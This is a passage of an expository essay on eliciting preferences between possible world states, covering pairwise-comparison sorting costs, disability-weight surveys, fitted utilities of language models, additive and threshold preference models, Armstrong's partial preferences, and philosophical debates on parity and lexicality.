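Any of the three futures can come first, depending on where the planner starts. Each time, merge sort skips one of the three pairs in the cycle and infers the opposite of what she would have answered. The planner gets a ranking with no sign of the cycle, because merge sort never includes a comparison whose answer could contradict the earlier ones.

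A question can also change the respondent's mind about later ones. MacIver's *Order dependence in preference elicitation* gives the example of a choice between $100 for certain and $200 if 1,000 logical formulas can all be true together. Finding out could take an enormous amount of work, so a sensible person takes the $100. But suppose the first question offers the $200 if one particular solution works. Checking a single solution is much easier, so she checks it and finds that it works. When she then hears the original question, she takes the $200.

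Her values are the same in both cases, but one sequence of questions gave her information that the other did not. MacIver points out that requiring consistency between her answers would not help much. If she had to stick to her first answer, she would keep turning down an easy $100, and if she had to be consistent from the start, she would have to work out every implication of her beliefs in advance. Something similar could happen with the town, where a question about life expectancy may make her think about care for the elderly for the first time, and she may answer every later question differently.

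### What wrong answers cost

If one answer in a hundred is wrong, a person who answers 8,530 questions will make about 85 mistakes. One remedy is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. Suppose she picks the better option with probability 0.5 + d. After k answers, the share favouring that option typically differs from 0.5 + d by about 0.5/√k. This error is half of d when k is 1/d², and the majority is then right about 97 per cent of the time. Reaching that level takes 16 answers per question if she picks the better option 75 per cent of the time, 100 if she picks it 60 per cent of the time, and 10,000 if she picks it 51 per cent of the time.

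Options that are nearly tied need many comparisons, however cleverly the questions are chosen. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) scores options by their chance of beating another option picked at random. It proves that any method that sorts options reliably by these scores needs a number of comparisons that grows with 1/gap², where the gap is the difference between two scores. Halving a gap therefore quadruples the number of comparisons. The paper's method needs only slightly more than this minimum.

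Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, found the exact cost in a simpler case, where every answer has the same probability p of being wrong. For long lists, the number of comparisons that is both necessary and sufficient is approximately

[1/I(p) + 1/((1 − 2p) × log2((1 − p)/p))] × n log2 n,

where I(p) = 1 + p log2 p + (1 − p) log2(1 − p). I(p) measures how much information an answer carries. It is close to 1 when mistakes are very rare, and falls to 0 at p = 0.5, when the respondent might as well toss a coin. If one answer in ten is wrong, the expression in square brackets is about 2.3, so ranking 1,000 options takes roughly 22,700 questions, or 63 hours.

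When the respondents are people, this is only a rough guide. The formula assumes that errors are as likely on an easy pair as on a near-tie, and that repeated answers are independent, but a respondent who sees the same question twice in an hour may remember her first answer.

Planners can ask fewer questions by choosing each pair based on the answers so far. Once D has lost to several mediocre futures, comparing it with the current favourite adds little information. Comparing two futures that seem about equally good is more informative. *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) notes that such adaptive selection typically needs fewer comparisons than a list of pairs fixed in advance. But adaptive selection also fills the interview with the pairs people waver on most, so respondents may tire sooner and make more mistakes.

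The same paper presents a method for finding an approximate ranking. That seems sensible for world states, because a planner who doesn't care which of two nearly equal futures ranks 412th and which 413th can skip the questions that take the most effort to resolve.

### Sharing the questions among thousands of people

The other way to handle a long list is to give each person a small part of it. The largest example is from the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that measures how much health people lose to diseases and injuries. It needs a "disability weight" for every condition, a number from 0 (full health) to 1 (a loss as bad as death).

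*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) estimated weights for 220 health states. These form 24,090 pairs, which one person would need 67 hours to compare at ten seconds each. The researchers instead surveyed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, mostly in their homes, and another 16,328 online. Respondents chose the healthier of two imaginary people described in simple language. In the household surveys, each person answered fifteen of these questions, about randomly chosen pairs from a shorter list of 108 states.

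Salomon and colleagues pooled 379,492 answers and analysed them with probit regression, which amounts to Thurstone's equal-variance model. This gave distances between the states but no zero or unit. To set those, they also asked some online respondents to compare the benefits of programmes that saved lives with those of programmes that prevented disease. The resulting weights ranged from below 0.01 for mild anaemia to 0.76 for acute schizophrenia. When they analysed each survey separately, the results correlated with the pooled ones at 0.9 or higher except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75.

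This agreement is impressive, given how inconsistent individual answers were. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) added 30,660 respondents from four European countries and extended the list to 235 states. Across the old and new surveys, 7,810 people saw the same pair in their first and fifteenth questions, and only 71 per cent gave the same answer. If every answer had the same chance of being wrong, that chance would be about 17 per cent. By Gu and Xu's formula, someone with that error rate would need about 36,500 questions to rank 1,000 options. With hundreds of thousands of answers, much of this randomness averages out, and the new weights for states common to both studies correlated with the old ones at 0.992.

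Errors that everyone shares do not average out. Adding a few words to the descriptions of two conditions raised their weights about sixfold. The first study's description of complete hearing loss left out its social effects. When Salomon and colleagues added difficulties in communicating and relating to other people, the weight rose from 0.033 to 0.215. Adding incontinence to the description of a treated spinal cord injury below the neck raised its weight from 0.047 to 0.296.

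Such wording can have lasting effects. *Headache disorders and the Global Burden of Disease study* reports that the project assigns a weight of 0.441 to migraine and 0.037 to tension-type headache, and suggests that the short descriptions do not describe either condition adequately. World states are harder to summarise than headaches, so a planner with a large budget might do better to spend it on testing descriptions than on recruiting more respondents.

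The pooled weights are also an average and may not match any one person's values. Nobody in the household surveys answered enough questions to reveal their own ranking. Fifteen comparisons can distinguish at most 32,768 rankings, but eight states can be ranked in 40,320 ways. The method treats disagreement between people as a sign that two states are close together on the scale, as with Thurstone's students.

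The average may still not represent a particular community. Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016), in *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, used paired comparisons in Lavender Hill, a poor area of Cape Town. According to *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*, the local weights differed significantly from the international ones. Some researchers now produce national weights. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* (Haagsma and Charalampous, 2024) did so with 3,994 Dutch respondents. National weights are still averages, but over a population that is more likely to share a way of life. People who agree on a fairly narrow question like "Which person is healthier?" might agree much less about which future of a town is better.

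### Five hundred world states and one respondent

Getting a full set of values from one respondent takes tens of thousands of questions, and language models will answer that many. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gave 23 models 500 short descriptions and asked which implied state of the world they preferred. The descriptions ranged from "You receive a kayak" to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. Each question was a forced choice between "A" and "B".

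The researchers asked about 2n log2 n pairs, which for 500 outcomes comes to 8,965 of the 124,750 possible ones. They selected them adaptively.

1. They began with random pairs, arranged so that each outcome appeared in two of them.
2. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. A model that always answers "A" regardless of content therefore counts as undecided.
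3. They fitted a version of Thurstone's model that gives every outcome its own average and its own spread.
4. From the pairs they had not yet used, they picked ones whose fitted averages were close together and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. They asked about up to 500 of these, fitted the model again and repeated the process.

Choosing pairs this way predicted the models' choices better than asking the same number of questions about random pairs. At ten seconds per answer, a person working nonstop would need almost three weeks to give as many answers as one model did (179,300).

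Mazeika and colleagues then used the fitted utilities to predict choices in randomly selected pairs that they had left out of the fitting. They predicted 92.0 per cent of these choices correctly for GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, and 50.3 per cent for a simulated respondent that answered at random. GPT-4o chose its preferred outcome in an average of 90.3 per cent of the repetitions. Random answers gave 58.7 per cent, as expected, since 20 tosses of a fair coin usually favour one side a little. Across the 23 models, predictions were more accurate for models with greater general ability. Translating the questions into other languages or introducing typing errors made little difference to GPT-4o's utilities.

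A single scale evidently accounts for most of GPT-4o's choices. But two outcomes drawn at random from such a varied list will usually be far apart on that scale, which makes the choice easy to predict, as it is between a kayak and an asteroid. High accuracy on these pairs is weaker evidence about close calls and exact tradeoffs.

The researchers studied such tradeoffs by measuring the utility of saving different numbers of lives in different countries. They fitted a curve in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, then used it to calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries. They found that GPT-4o treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. This ratio is less reliable than the overall ranking, because a small error in utility can become a large error in the number of lives on a logarithmic curve.

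The descriptions also never specified what the rest of the world was like, a weakness Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a model that believes cancer has already been cured may place little value on news of a cure.

Other researchers have since used the method to test how consistent a model's preferences are. For example, in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) used 500 items to show that training models on invented facts can make their unrelated preferences much less decisive.

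### Do the utilities predict behaviour?

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire, and checked whether each answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models named that option in more than 60 per cent of cases. Answering these questions takes more than picking "A" or "B", but the model is still only naming the option it prefers.

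Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They first fitted utilities for seven newer models in four areas: lives saved by religion, by nationality and by animal species, and political policies. The fits predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. A panel of three language models judged which of the two texts was better without being told which outcome each was written for.

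The texts written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6, so the incentive had no detectable effect. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. When the researchers added a direct appeal to make a strong effort, the texts won 76.8 per cent of the time, with reliable improvements in 25 of the 28 combinations, which shows that the models could write better texts and that the judges could recognise them.

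One possible explanation is that outcomes in the bottom third of a ranking need not be bad. In three of the four areas, even the low-ranked outcome would save a person's or an animal's life, which might be enough to motivate a model to write a good essay. Pairwise comparisons cannot rule this out, because their scale has no true zero. Zhou and Ackerman's results for harmful outcomes fit this explanation. When winning would fund something harmful, the models' texts won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with texts written for no stated outcome. But the explanation also implies that a highly ranked outcome should motivate a model more than no stated outcome, and the researchers found no such effect.

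The results are therefore evidence against treating a fitted utility as a measure of motivation, at least for these tasks. They provide less evidence about whether it predicts other choices. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and patterns of refusal, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Fitted utilities seem to predict behaviour better when the behaviour is a choice between options.

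## Predicting preferences between states nobody has compared

So far the planner has worked from a list of options, but nobody can write out a list of all possible world states. Twenty yes-or-no features ("Does the town have a hospital?", "Does it have a railway station?") already give 2^20 = 1,048,576 states and about 550 billion pairs. Even the most efficient sorting method would need more than 19 million questions to rank the states. The usual approach is to ask about a few states, use the answers to estimate how much each feature matters, and calculate the remaining preferences from those estimates.

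### Weights for features

The simplest way to do this is the additive model:

u(x) = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wdxd.

Here x1 to xd are the state's values on d features, and each weight is the utility of one more unit of its feature. The planner needs 20 weights instead of a million utilities.

The town has three features. If the planner measures everything in dollars of average income, the two unknown weights are the values of an extra year of life expectancy and an extra square kilometre of forest. Life expectancy is four years higher in future B than in A, but average income is $10,000 lower, so a respondent who picks B must value an extra year at more than $2,500. Other answers narrow the range further.

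| Question | Answer | Values ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? | B | A year is worth less than $2,500 |
| A or C? | A | A km² is worth more than $333 |
| B, or A with an income of $54,000? | A with $54,000 | A year is worth more than $3,500 |
| C, or A with an income of $45,000? | C | A km² is worth less than $167 |

On a graph with the two unknown values as axes, each question corresponds to a line, and the answer rules out every point on one side of it. After four answers, the remaining points form a small rectangle.

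The planner can now predict answers about futures that the respondent has never seen. For example, future E has an income of $42,000, a life expectancy of 80 years and 30 km² of forest. It has $8,000 less income than A, but two more years of life expectancy and 20 km² more forest. Even at the lowest values still possible, these gains are worth $5,000 + $3,333 = $8,333, so she should prefer E to A. If E had only 25 km² of forest, the gains could be worth anything from $7,500 to $12,000, and the planner would have to ask her.

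A good question cuts the remaining region roughly in half whichever way she answers. Market researchers have used this idea since the early 2000s to learn which product features customers want. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility*, point out that successive cuts can be almost parallel, so nobody had proved that the standard method always narrows the weights to a single point. They make the cuts at right angles to one another and prove that the region then shrinks at a steady rate. Their proof assumes that the respondent never makes a mistake. If she misreads the first question in the table and picks A, the planner eliminates every value above $2,500, including the true one, and no later cut can bring it back.

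PAPRIKA, short for "Potentially All Pairwise RanKings of all possible Alternatives", is a commercial method based on a similar idea. It gives points to each level of each criterion, such as 0 for poor references and 27 for good ones, and adds them up. Each question involves only two criteria, with everything else equal, such as "Would you rather have four more years of life expectancy or $10,000 more income?" Like merge sort, the software skips every pair whose answer follows from earlier ones. It then calculates points that fit all the answers.

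Eight criteria with four levels each produce 65,536 possible alternatives and over two billion pairs in which each alternative is better than the other on at least one criterion. PAPRIKA can rank all the alternatives with about 95 questions, which is about as many as people seem willing to answer. But the questions say "everything else equal" without specifying whether everything else is good or bad. PAPRIKA assumes this wouldn't change the respondent's answers, and those answers can't be used to check whether it would.

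### Forty questions about heart transplants

Surveys about organ allocation usually ask which of two patients should get the organ. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues instead asked which outcomes the whole system should produce, which is much closer to comparing world states. The six features describing each outcome were the years of life gained per donated heart, the share of waiting patients who survive a year, the share who receive a transplant within a year, the transplant rates for socially and for biologically disadvantaged patients, and the distance hearts travel. In one question, option B had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than option A, but 55 fewer transplants for patients from poor communities.

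Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call". In the basic theory, the third answer means the two outcomes have exactly the same utility. In a more realistic version, it means their utilities differ by less than some margin.

Zilberstein and colleagues prove that learning d weights to within e takes at least on the order of d log(1/e) questions. As with sorting, the proof counts the possibilities that the questions must distinguish. Dividing the space of possible weights into cells of width e gives on the order of (1/e)^d cells. A question with three possible answers can at best reduce the remaining cells to a third, so the number of questions must grow with the logarithm of the number of cells. Doubling the number of weights therefore roughly doubles the minimum number of questions, while halving e adds only a fixed number per weight. The formula omits a constant factor, so it doesn't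 give an exact count.

The researchers combined two methods of choosing questions. The cutting-plane method works like the town example, and each new cut passes through the centre of the remaining region. It makes quick progress at first but can stall, and nobody can say in advance how many questions it will need. Sieving starts with a large set of imaginary outcomes, chosen so that the best one for the person approximately reveals their weights, whatever those weights are. The person ranks a small random sample, and the algorithm then eliminates outcomes that cannot be the best, on average at least half of those remaining in each round. The expected number of questions has a guaranteed limit, which grows with roughly the square of the number of features. The hybrid method asks up to 30 cutting-plane questions and then sieves whatever is left.

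In simulations with six features, cutting planes alone needed up to about 50 questions and sieving alone needed more than 100 at high precision. The hybrid needed fewer than either, while choosing questions at random had not reached the target after 250. A 2024 algorithm was about as fast as the hybrid, but the hybrid's error was 30 per cent smaller when the simulated answers were noisy.

Twenty-six people from academic communities then completed the real survey. They needed 39.8 questions on average (range 17 to 74). Each also answered ten random test questions, and the fitted weights predicted 75.8 per cent of these answers, or 80.0 per cent without the "too close to call" answers. In most of the errors, the outcome the person chose scored at most 0.1 below the other, and counting these predictions as correct raises the figure to 91.2 per cent. The accuracy may be close to the maximum,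 given how often people contradict themselves when they see the same question twice.

Thirteen participants had also explained their choices in writing. The researchers gave these participants' answers and explanations to language models, which could in principle use considerations that a weighted sum leaves out. The best language model predicted 79.2 per cent of this group's test answers, compared with 82.3 per cent for the weighted sum.

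Years of life gained received the largest average weight (0.37), followed by survival on the waiting list (0.28). The weight on transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a few people must have cared about it far more than the rest. Zilberstein and colleagues used the average weights to design an allocation policy. In a simulation based on 2019 data, it achieved 95 per cent of the utility of the best possible policy with perfect foresight, compared with 66 per cent for the current American policy. Because utility was calculated with the fitted function, this result shows that a computer can pursue these weights effectively but doesn't show that the weights are right.

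The sample was small and excluded people who gave up, on average after 8.3 questions. Even so, one person can manage forty questions, whereas every method for long unstructured lists required too many.

### When the whole is not the sum of its parts

The additive model assumes that each extra unit of a feature is worth the same as the last. The earlier lottery example violates this assumption. It gave futures D, C, A and B utilities of 0, 0.3, 0.75 and 1. The only weights that reproduce these utilities are about 0.032 for each $1,000 of income, 0.143 for each year of life and −0.004 for each square kilometre of forest. The planner would conclude that she dislikes forest, although nothing she said suggests it. Giving each level of a feature its own points, as PAPRIKA does, would fit the same utilities with a positive value for forest.

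Giving each feature its own points doesn't work when features interact. Suppose a town could get any combination of a hospital on an island, a bridge to the island, and a park. A respondent prefers the hospital to the park if the bridge is built, but prefers the park if it isn't, because nobody could reach the hospital. No additive model can represent both preferences. In each comparison, the bridge is in both options or in neither, so its points cancel and the model ranks the hospital and the park the same way both times.

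The planner can add an extra weight for the hospital and the bridge together. But if she doesn't know which features interact, she has to allow for every pair. Twenty features form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, which brings the total to 210 weights. The participants in the heart study answered about 40 questions for six weights. At the same rate, 20 weights would take about 130 questions and 210 weights about 1,400. Features can also interact in groups of three or more, and a model that covers every possible combination has 1,048,575 weights, one fewer than the number of states.

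Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if we assume only that improving one feature never makes an outcome worse, the information needed to find the best outcome for two people grows exponentially with the number of features in the worst case. The planner must therefore make strong assumptions about how features combine if it is to ask only a few questions.

### Rules of thumb

A person may not be weighing up all the features. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews about who should get a donated kidney. Some people cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. Others counted the features in favour of each patient and chose the patient with more.

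Cousins and colleagues built a two-stage model. In the first stage, an "editing rule" converts each feature into a score. The rule can be a straight line, a threshold, a curve that flattens out, or a flat line for a feature the person ignores. One feature can also change the rule for another. In the second stage, the model adds up each patient's scores and turns the difference between the two totals into a choice, for example with the Bradley-Terry formula.

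They tested it on data from two earlier studies, in which 15 and 40 people chose between pairs of kidney patients described by four or five features. They fitted a separate model to 70 per cent of each person's answers and used it to predict the rest. They also created five artificial decision-makers who followed known rules of thumb. One gave a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to any patient with dependants and a point to anyone who had waited more than six years, with some random noise added.

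| Model | First study | Second study | Artificial decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression (simple weights) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

With real people, the two-stage model was barely more accurate than simple weights, but it described their decision-making differently. According to the model, one participant cared much more about the difference between no dependants and one than between one and two, and cared about years of life gained only if the patient had no dependants. The model predicted 78 per cent of this person's choices and logistic regression predicted 76 per cent, a difference smaller than the variation between repetitions of the test.

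So a planner can't tell from this kind of accuracy whether someone weighs features or uses thresholds. The two methods differ in unusual cases. For a patient with nine dependants, simple weights would add nine times the value of one dependant, while a threshold would add that value only once.

People may also ignore different features in different questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on robots that learn what people want, uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which a feature can drop out of a single comparison. Before asking a question, the robot has to assume which features the person will ignore, because it doesn't learn this from the answer. A planner who shows people six numbers at once also doesn't know which ones they will ignore.

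### States unlike any in the sample

A model that predicts held-out pairs well may still fail on unfamiliar states, because the held-out pairs come from the same source as the pairs used to fit the model. The test questions in the heart study used the same six features over the same ranges, and GPT-4o's held-out choices were all between outcomes that had already appeared in other pairs.

The town example shows how predictions can go wrong outside the range of states compared. The four answers in the first table put the value of a square kilometre of forest between $167 and $333. The planner asked only about futures with 10 to 40 km² of forest, but the formula also applies to a town with 2,000 km². Even at the lower figure, the extra forest would be worth over $330,000 of average income. The model therefore ranks this town above future A even if its residents have no income.

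In the discussion under *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019), participants debated how serious this problem is. One distinguished predicting moral answers of the kind already collected from predicting answers about new situations, which they compared to learning to write the numbers 0 to 20 in binary and then having to write 33. The same person added that people who agree on every everyday case can reach very different conclusions about unfamiliar ones. Another proposed finding all the reasonable ways to extend the known answers, constructing cases where these extensions give different answers, and asking people about those cases, which is the cutting-plane idea again. The objection was that people's answers about strange cases are often contradictory, and that they rarely spend enough time thinking about them.

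A planner can at least run a harder test by leaving out a whole group of cases. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) does this with models of risky choice, using data from 44 groups of people. It tests how well a model predicts choices within a group and how well a model fitted to some groups predicts choices in others. For the town, the planner could fit the weights without any heavily forested futures and then predict choices about those. This would expose the error in the forest example, but it can't cover kinds of futures nobody has thought of.

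### Armstrong's partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who wanted to give AI systems an account of one person's values, proposed treating each answer as valid only within the situation the person had in mind. In *Partial preferences and models* (2019), he divides the facts about a world into a foreground, which the person is thinking about, and a background, which the person takes for granted. Someone who decides to run home instead of walking is thinking about tiredness and the time. The position of the Voyager 2 space probe is in the background, and would matter only if the probe were about to hit the runner. The preference for running therefore holds only while the background stays within a normal range.

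Armstrong would collect these partial preferences with short hypothetical questions, extend each one to other worlds, weight it and add up the results. Some questions don't work because they set off a chain of reasoning that draws on several preferences at once. In *Simple and composite partial preferences* (2019), he gives the example of whether ten firefighters should enter the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic if there is a 10 per cent chance that they will all die. Most questions about whole world states probably draw on several preferences too.

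The details proved difficult, and Armstrong changed the definition twice within six months. The original version compared only two foreground situations at a time, so it could not express "the more people smile, the better". The second version, in *Toy model piece #1* (2019), arranges comparable worlds in chains from worst to best, spaces them evenly and centres each chain on zero. Readers found two problems with this:

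- One chain might rank worlds in which everyone has food and shelter, and another might rank worlds of extreme poverty. Both would have the same average utility. Armstrong replied that the person's preference for having enough food over extreme poverty would enter as a third partial preference.
- A chain of four worlds gets the values −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a chain of three gets −2, 0 and 2, so the best world of the longer chain comes out ahead. If we add two near-copies of the worst world to the shorter chain, differing only in the position of an atom, its top value rises to 4 and the order reverses. Armstrong's answer was to treat the tiny differences as a separate preference with a very low weight.

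The third version, in *Toy model piece #4* (2019), defines a preference by a specific change to a world, such as removing one person. This works in a village, on a crowded Earth or in a civilisation that spans many stars. But we can't put a trillion people in the village and leave everything else the same. The additive model allows such combinations because it treats features as if they could all vary independently.

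Armstrong also proposed a cautious rule for extending preferences to unfamiliar worlds, where things that normally occur together may not. For example, slavery normally involves people who don't want to be slaves, so our objections to it are harder to apply to a species that enjoys servitude. In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* (2019), he suggests giving such worlds an automatic penalty, which other preferences can outweigh. *Models of preferences in distant situations* (2019) clarifies that the penalty is for moral ambiguity and not for strangeness as such, so a world with spaceships but today's morality would not receive it.

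One reader argued that the penalty follows from how a planner would use the scores. A planner who looks for the best of all conceivable worlds will tend to find one that the model greatly overrates, like the penniless town in the forest. If the model underrates a world, the planner only misses an opportunity. This seems to be the best argument for the rule, and Armstrong later accepted it. Another reader objected that the rule favours the status quo, since people with different values could use it to avoid a world like ours. Armstrong replied that he was trying to describe the values of a particular person at a particular time, so that person's current values should get special treatment.

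Under the rule, a planner avoids an ambiguous world for now, but the rule doesn't predict what the person would prefer there. Armstrong later worked on how to carry a concept over to changed circumstances, but in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he acknowledged that after extreme changes it can be "really not clear what to do".

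## Pairs that have no clear answer

An additive model can compare any two futures, including pairs on which the respondent has no view. She may lack a view for several reasons, and the planner needs to know which one applies, because more information or a better-worded question would settle some of these pairs but not others.

### Differences too small to notice

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, imagined someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. In a row of 401 cups, the first has one cube and each later cup has a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so he is indifferent between each cup and the next. But he prefers the first cup to the last, so his indifference is not transitive.

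Luce called preferences of this kind a semiorder. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, gives the standard definition, which has three conditions:

- Nobody prefers an option to itself.
- Anyone who prefers W to X and Y to Z also prefers W to Z or Y to X.
- Anyone who prefers W to X and X to Y also prefers W to Z or Z to Y, whatever Z is.

On a finite list, a person's preferences meet these conditions exactly when there are a utility function u and a threshold δ such that she prefers X to Y if and only if u(X) > u(Y) + δ. The third condition follows because two noticeable steps put W more than 2δ above Y, so Z cannot be within δ of both.

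Dzhafarov and Perry (2014), in *Perceptual matching and sorites*, doubt that such chains of unnoticeable steps exist in perception. People sometimes call two identical stimuli different, so researchers have to infer which stimuli match from many answers. In their experiment, participants moved a dot in one circle until it matched the position of a dot in a second circle, then adjusted a third to match the first, and continued around the ring for hundreds of trials. If small unnoticed errors had added up, the dots would have drifted, but Dzhafarov and Perry found no reliable drift.

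On this statistical view, neighbouring cups differ very slightly. Suppose the drinker prefers the first cup to the last in 99 per cent of tastings, and utility falls evenly from cup to cup. In Thurstone's equal-variance model, the drinker then prefers each cup to its sweeter neighbour 50.2 per cent of the time, and would need about 186,000 tastings for a reliable majority. Comparing cups that are far apart and inferring the rest is much easier.

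A written description of a world state makes even a tiny difference visible, so anyone can see that $50,001 is more than $50,000. The problem is instead that small changes add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Warren Quinn's example of a man with a pain device in his body. The device has 1,000 steps, and each week he may turn it up by one, which hurts negligibly more and earns him $10,000. He can never turn it down. He may end up in such pain that he would give back all the money to return to zero.

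The forest in future A covers 1,000 hectares. If the town can sell one hectare at a time at a good price, a respondent might approve every sale and still prefer the original town to one with no forest. Her answers would then form a cycle, but a planner who asked her to compare only futures one hectare apart would not discover it.

### Neither better nor equally good

Other pairs are hard because the options are so different. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, compares a career as a corporate lawyer with one as a philosopher and sets out what she calls the small-improvement argument:

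1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the legal career without it.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the philosophical one.
4. The original careers were therefore not equally good, since anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other.

Many philosophers conclude that the two careers are incomparable, but this follows only if "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two things can compare. A respondent might make the same judgements about futures B and C. Both have an average income of $40,000, but B offers four more years of life and C offers 30 km² more forest. If she cannot choose between them, she probably still could not choose if B's average income were $100 higher.

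A threshold can produce the same pattern after one noticeable improvement, but not after two. Suppose she prefers B with $2,000 more to B with $1,000 more, and prefers that to plain B. By the third condition for a semiorder, she must then prefer the $2,000 version to C, unless she already preferred C to plain B. So if she notices and welcomes each extra $1,000 but still can't choose after five of them, a single fixed threshold does not explain her difficulty.

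Some philosophers reply that one of the futures is better, or they are equally good, and she just doesn't know which. Chang answers with the example of coffee and tea. Someone who has tried both can judge that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better to her than the coffee either. It is hard to see what she could be ignorant of. Chang also imagines an appointments committee that has studied two candidates' work exhaustively and concludes that neither has shown more philosophical talent. The committee has positive evidence for this conclusion, so it isn't merely unsure who is better.

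Chang also makes a more abstract argument. The legal career becomes worse than the philosophical one if we cut the lawyer's salary enough, and better if we raise it enough. If the two careers were exactly equal at some salary in between, a one-dollar raise, from 50 cents below that salary to 50 cents above it, would take the legal career from worse to better. Chang finds this implausible for such different careers.

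Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, accept what Chang finds implausible. They argue that the logic of words like "better" and "taller" guarantees that if two things can both be assessed for goodness or height, one is at least as good or as tall as the other. They consider this as much a part of that logic as transitivity. If they are right, there is a fact about how B and C compare, but the planner still can't learn it from a respondent who doesn't know it.

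Others hold that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. It may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald, and counting his hairs would not settle it. It may also be neither true nor false that B is better than C, and an extra $100 does not change that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Broome went further and argued that vagueness rules out pairs in which neither option is better and the two are not equally good, but other philosophers have found many counterexamples to the principle behind his argument. A more modest argument for the vagueness view is that everyone already accepts that some words are vague, so we need not add anything more mysterious.

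Chang herself thinks such options can be compared, but by a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. She imagines a series of sculptors that runs from Michelangelo to a very bad one, in which each differs from the one before only in being slightly worse in one respect. Mozart is comparable with the bad sculptor because he is clearly more creative. Chang thinks that such a small difference between sculptors cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so she concludes that Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

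Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable with". Similar reasoning, removing one hair at a time, would prove that a man with a full head of hair is bald. Chang anticipated this objection and rejects it, but it seems serious because the argument depends on every small step being valid.

The planner doesn't have to settle this debate, but the explanations suggest different next steps. If the respondent is ignorant, more information about B and C should help. If "better" is vague, it might help to ask a narrower question, such as which future is better for people's health. If the futures are on a par or cannot be compared at all, neither step will produce an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preferences gives a possible example of such a pair, the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

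### When no number of headaches is enough

A person may also hold that one life of torture is worse than any number of mild headaches. She has no trouble with the question, but her answer is hard to put on a scale. Knutsson (2016) surveys this idea, which philosophers call lexicality, and distinguishes two forms:

- **Strong lexicality:** any amount of one bad thing, however small, is worse than any amount of another, however large.
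- **Weak lexicality:** some amount of one bad thing is worse than any amount of another.

The claim that a life of torture is worse than any number of headaches requires only the weak form. Under the strong form, even a second of torture would be worse than any number of headaches.

Comparisons between outcomes that are certain cannot reveal such a priority. Suppose the longest list of headaches in the interview has a million entries. The planner can fit all her answers by giving each headache a utility of −1 and the life of torture −1,000,001. She would give the same answers if she thought that two million headaches were worse than the torture. A longer list only raises the number of headaches that the planner knows she considers less bad than the torture.

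If n headaches have a utility of −n/(n + 1,000,000) and torture has a utility of −2, then no number of headaches is as bad as torture. Each extra headache makes the total worse, but the total never reaches −1.

People who give identical answers about outcomes that are certain can give different answers about lotteries. Someone with the utilities just described would accept a one-in-ten chance of torture (expected utility −0.2) to prevent a million headaches (−0.5). Someone who gives absolute priority to avoiding torture would refuse at any probability above zero. Her preferences violate the continuity axiom, so no single number per outcome can represent them. Knutsson describes a representation with two numbers, the first for the graver harm and the second for the milder one. Two tortures and four headaches, written (−2, −4), are worse than one torture and five headaches, written (−1, −5),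 because the second number counts only when the first numbers are equal.

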